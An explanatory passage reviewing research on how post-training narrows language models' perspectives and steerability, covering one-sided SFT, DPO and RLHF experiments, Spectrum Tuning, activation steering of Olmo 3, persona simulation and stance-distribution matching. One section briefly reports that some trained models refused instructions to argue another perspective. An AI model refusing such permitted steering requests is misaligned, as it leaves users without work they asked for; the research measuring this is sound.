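Most measurements of narrowing cover only a model's default behaviour. For example, few of the prompts used to measure Olmo 3's loss of diversity in post-training asked for a particular view or voice. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) also measured steerability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They distinguish default collapse, in which ordinary answers settle on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which instructions to take another perspective stop working.

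### One-sided training

Dierking and colleagues made models one-sided and measured what else changed. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The two answers lie at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, which come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cross-country surveys. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another is whether to defend a view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

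The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve copies per model. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on about half of the questions and tested on the rest, including every question about work or family.

Each copy answered the test questions under three kinds of prompt. The default prompt asked which action the copy would take. The steering prompt described one end of the dimension as a principle that the copy had to follow without exception. The recognition prompt described one end and asked which action matched it, regardless of the copy's own preference. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the copy chose the matching action for both ends, so a copy that always chose the same action scored zero.

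The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1, in per cent. The last row comes from a repair that the researchers tried afterwards:

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After SFT | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After further training on recognition | 90 | 95 | 94 |

Steerability had already dropped to 27 per cent after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The final figures were about the same for work and family, which never came up in training, so the copies had learned a general preference and not just a set of answers. The other two models followed the same pattern under SFT.

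Models with a narrow default did not always become less steerable. DPO has a setting that controls how far training may move a model from its starting point. At every setting, the trained GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost all the time. Yet more than 80 per cent of questions remained steerable at the most restrictive setting, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at the least restrictive.

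For RLHF, the evidence that steerability falls with training pressure is weaker. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was smaller. But by the end of training, the RLHF models gave the two answer letters only 13 to 41 per cent of their probability on average, so the scores reflect only a small part of their predictions. When the models answered in their own words, longer training still made them less steerable, but those with the smallest penalty ended up the most steerable.

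RLHF also exaggerated the majority preference in its training data. With the smallest penalty, a model whose preference data favoured one side on 75 per cent of questions chose that side 93 per cent of the time. It chose that side about as often when the data favoured it on every question.

### Unable or unwilling

A model that doesn't follow a steering prompt may be refusing, or it may be unable to identify which answer the prompt calls for. The recognition test helps distinguish these cases, because a model that was only refusing would still identify the matching action. Dierking and colleagues found that when steering failed on a question, recognition usually failed too. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

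A model can fail the recognition test without having lost the other perspective, because the test closely resembles the training. A copy that has learned to pick the individualist action whenever two actions are listed will fail both tests, even if it retains the concept of collectivism.

Answers in the models' own words suggest that something like this happened. A judge model rated them from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. When told to argue for the side opposed to its training, Llama 3.1 averaged 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. The finished copies almost never chose the opposing action from a list, but when they answered in their own words, they still leaned towards it on average.

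The researchers then trained the finished copies on recognition questions about both ends of the dimension, without any steering prompts. Steerability rose above 90 per cent within a few updates, while the default mostly stayed where SFT had put it. In free text, the copies followed instructions slightly better than the original model had, averaging 6.63. This quick recovery suggests that SFT suppressed the ability without erasing it. It does not prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and training on one may directly improve the other.

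A smaller experiment with survey questions gives another reason to doubt that recognition and steerability always rise and fall together. Dierking and colleagues selected 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. After SFT towards one group's answers, steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 per cent.

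### From one-sided labels to a teacher's traces

None of these experiments involved distillation from a reasoning model. They are relevant because the SFT runs used hard labels, so each question had one answer with a target probability of 1. Sequence distillation applies the same kind of cross-entropy loss to a teacher's text, although in the SFT runs on Llama and Gemma the researchers calculated the loss over the two listed actions instead of the whole vocabulary. A heavily distilled student may lose steerability in the same way, but this is an inference.

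The comparison could mislead in either direction. Each copy trained on fewer than 260 questions, whereas a distillation set can contain hundreds of thousands of examples. But most of these may be mathematics and code, which have little direct bearing on a value such as individualism. A teacher's answer to a contested question may describe several views, while every SFT label here favoured the same side. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for the models they tested. Giving the three kinds of prompt to R1-Distill-Llama-70B and its starting model would test the inference directly.

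### Working out a perspective from examples

Dierking and colleagues told their models which perspective to take, but in other cases a model has to infer it from examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tests, for instance, whether a model can predict a person's next survey answer after seeing up to 20 of their others. To do this well, the model has to let the prompt override its prior expectations. In a translation task, by contrast, examples mainly bring out a skill the model already has.

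Sorensen and colleagues set three requirements for modelling varied output: this kind of in-context steerability, coverage of the valid answers, and a match to a target distribution, such as the split of opinion in a country.

One study collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 76 comparisons of accuracy, the instruct model did significantly worse in 35 and significantly better in 7. On eight standard tests of ability, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The instruct models were therefore less adaptable than the base models, but not less capable in general.

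Much of the harm was overconfidence. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, the Gemma base model was right 42.1 per cent of the time and the instruct model 40.4 per cent. But the instruct model's average loss was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model, which means that the probability it assigned to people's actual answers was, as a geometric average, about a thirteenth of the base model's. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223, compared with 0.015 for the base model.

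The instruct models were also further from the target distribution than their base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was the Llama instruct model, which was better than its base at predicting draws from an urn, although Sorensen and colleagues write that the instruct models were further from the target on every task. None of these comparisons isolates distillation, since they measure the combined effect of all the post-training.

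Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' proposed remedy, uses the same loss as SFT but different training data. Each training sequence starts with a task description, followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers or draws from one distribution. The loss is calculated only on the outputs. Before the first output, the model has only the description, so it minimises its loss by giving each possible output the right probability. After that, it can lower its loss by adjusting to the outputs it has already seen. About a fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to rely on the earlier outputs.

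The researchers trained the three base models on about 39,000 of these sequences, once each. They then counted how many different valid answers each model gave in 100 attempts, averaged over 22 new tasks and the three model families:

| Prompt | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Three examples and a description | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

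Base models gave many different valid answers, but only when the prompt included examples. With a description alone, fewer than 20 per cent of their answers were valid. Spectrum-tuned models needed no examples and came closest to the target distributions, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.069, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruct models. On the steerability tasks, Spectrum-tuned models mostly matched the base models.

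Spectrum Tuning worked nearly as well on the instruct models as on the base models. Given only a description, the tuned instruct models produced 33.4 different valid answers, and their average divergence from the target distributions was the same as that of the tuned base models. The test tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, so the models could not have just memorised this variety. The instruct models had either kept much of their range through post-training or relearned it quickly.

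### Steering Olmo 3 from the inside

A small experiment on Olmo 3 seems to contradict the idea that heavy distillation makes a model rigid. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) steered models by changing their activations instead of their prompts. It trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters that modifies some of the model's weight matrices, on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "honest" or "dishonest". The adapter learns to push the model's activations in opposite directions along the line between honest and dishonest, and a single setting from −1 to +1 controls the push.

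Clark then recorded which answers changed between the two ends of this range, on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty may compete with values such as loyalty. The score, called Steering F1, rises with the number of changes in the right direction, minus those in the wrong direction. It falls when answers to unrelated control questions change. The table shows the scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, out of 100:

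| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4 | 0.3 |

The base model scored zero. Clark suggests that training on reasoning preserves structure that steering can use, while training focused on safety reduces it.

Scores this low support few conclusions. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B. Its scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across random seeds, about as large as the whole range in the table. The Olmo scores cover only honesty. Clark also found the method unreliable on models with more than 4 billion parameters unless the settings were tuned for each model.

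The base model's score of zero is another reason for caution. Sorensen and colleagues found base models more adaptable than instruct models, so the Olmo test probably also measures something else, such as how well a model follows the format of the questions. The table also doesn't compare a distilled branch with an undistilled one, because the Instruct branch was built on Think's SFT checkpoint.

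Even in the finished Think model, the steering was not specific to honesty. Moving the setting from −1 to +1 shifted answers about honesty by 0.8 nats, answers to mathematics questions by 1.0, and answers about arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, by 1.6. Prompting gave no better control. Telling the model to be honest lowered the honesty score from 0.3 to −0.4, as did telling it to be dishonest.

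### Writing as other people

Some users need a model to sound like particular people, for example to simulate customers or survey respondents. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models are better suited to this than instruct models. They call a well-calibrated model of this kind a persona mixture model, because its prediction of the next remark is an average over possible speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u the next remark and z the speaker's state, including beliefs, mood and aims, then

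P(u | c) = Σ P(z | c) P(u | c, z),

where the sum runs over possible states. A sample of someone's conversation gives more weight to speakers like that person. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality in z largely independent of the conversation, so the same evidence has less effect.

One study compared how seven base models and their post-trained versions continued real conversations as the human participant. On three sets of conversations, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of texts are and gives 1 when they are indistinguishable. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

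One travel-planning task used a simulated traveller with ten wishes, including outdoor seating because of Covid. When the assistant opened by asking how the traveller was, the human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The instruct model gave the same reply but immediately added a request for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, instruct models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

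The instruct models received only a short, general instruction to continue as the user. They might have been more lifelike if they had been told how real users behave, so the results are better evidence of a strong default than of a lost ability.

Researchers compared how often people and models used each sequence of three moves, such as a request, an answer and a further question, in dialogues about bookings and travel information. The post-trained version of Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, was furthest from human behaviour, with a divergence of 0.389, compared with 0.331 for its base model. But post-training doesn't always increase the divergence, since the instruct version of Qwen2.5 14B was slightly closer to people than its base.

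The lowest divergence, 0.280, came from a setup Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, in which a base model writes several replies and an instruct model chooses one without rewriting it. The replies were still nearly as varied as the base model's own.

To play a role well, a model needs some idea of how different people speak. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models two consecutive lines of dialogue, mostly from novels and screenplays, and asking who spoke the second. The best model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for people. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did only slightly better than Qwen2.5, while QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did much better.

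The result gives no sign that distillation damaged the student's ability to tell speakers apart. The difference between the two reasoning models resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found in factual recall. But a model could identify speakers well and still be unable to write in any voice but its own.

### Options for someone who needs many voices

A first test of a distilled model is to describe the desired voice in the prompt, include samples of it, and read the model's free-text answers. A multiple-choice test may make the model look more rigid than it is.

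If prompting a distilled model fails, the model it started as, before distillation, may do better. Three of DeepSeek's six students, for example, started as general base models that anyone can download. However, a base model needs examples, sometimes wanders off the subject and can lose track of a speaker's aims in a long conversation. It can also produce harmful text that post-training would have made less likely. An instruct model can be paired with it to reject unsuitable replies, but the user then has to run two models and generate several replies for each one used. Kang and colleagues add that both base and instruct models struggle to imitate people who know less than they do.

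Spectrum Tuning removes the need for examples but requires a training run. The resulting models do worse than instruct models on standard tests of ability and often miss precise requirements such as "in five words". Someone who also wants a distilled model's reasoning would probably have to keep both models.

Recognition training keeps the existing model and most of its default, but it requires questions whose answers are labelled for each perspective. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, it also left an average of 13 per cent of free-text answers unusable, and 79 per cent in one of the twelve copies. Another copy largely lost its trained default, choosing the trained side on only 35 per cent of questions.

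An adapter like Clark's controls one trait at a time, so each trait needs its own adapter. Training one for a model with 4 billion parameters takes about an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The Olmo results suggest that an adapter may also change unrelated answers.

A developer who wants varied answers even when nobody asks for them can change the default itself. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear. During training, a judge model rates the position of each sampled answer. Positions that are rarer than the target earn a bonus, and positions that are too common incur a penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give perspective s a share p(s) and the target share is q(s). In theory, the best compromise is proportional to

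p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the target counts. If RLHF would produce a split of 95 to 5, the target is an even split and α is 0.5, the result is about 81 to 19.

In two trial runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL divergence from the target mix of views fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. The method needs a judge to rate answers throughout training, and someone has to choose the target mix. Because the method matches that mix across all relevant questions combined, a model could meet the target while always giving the same one-sided answer to any particular question. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model trained this way would argue for the other side when asked.
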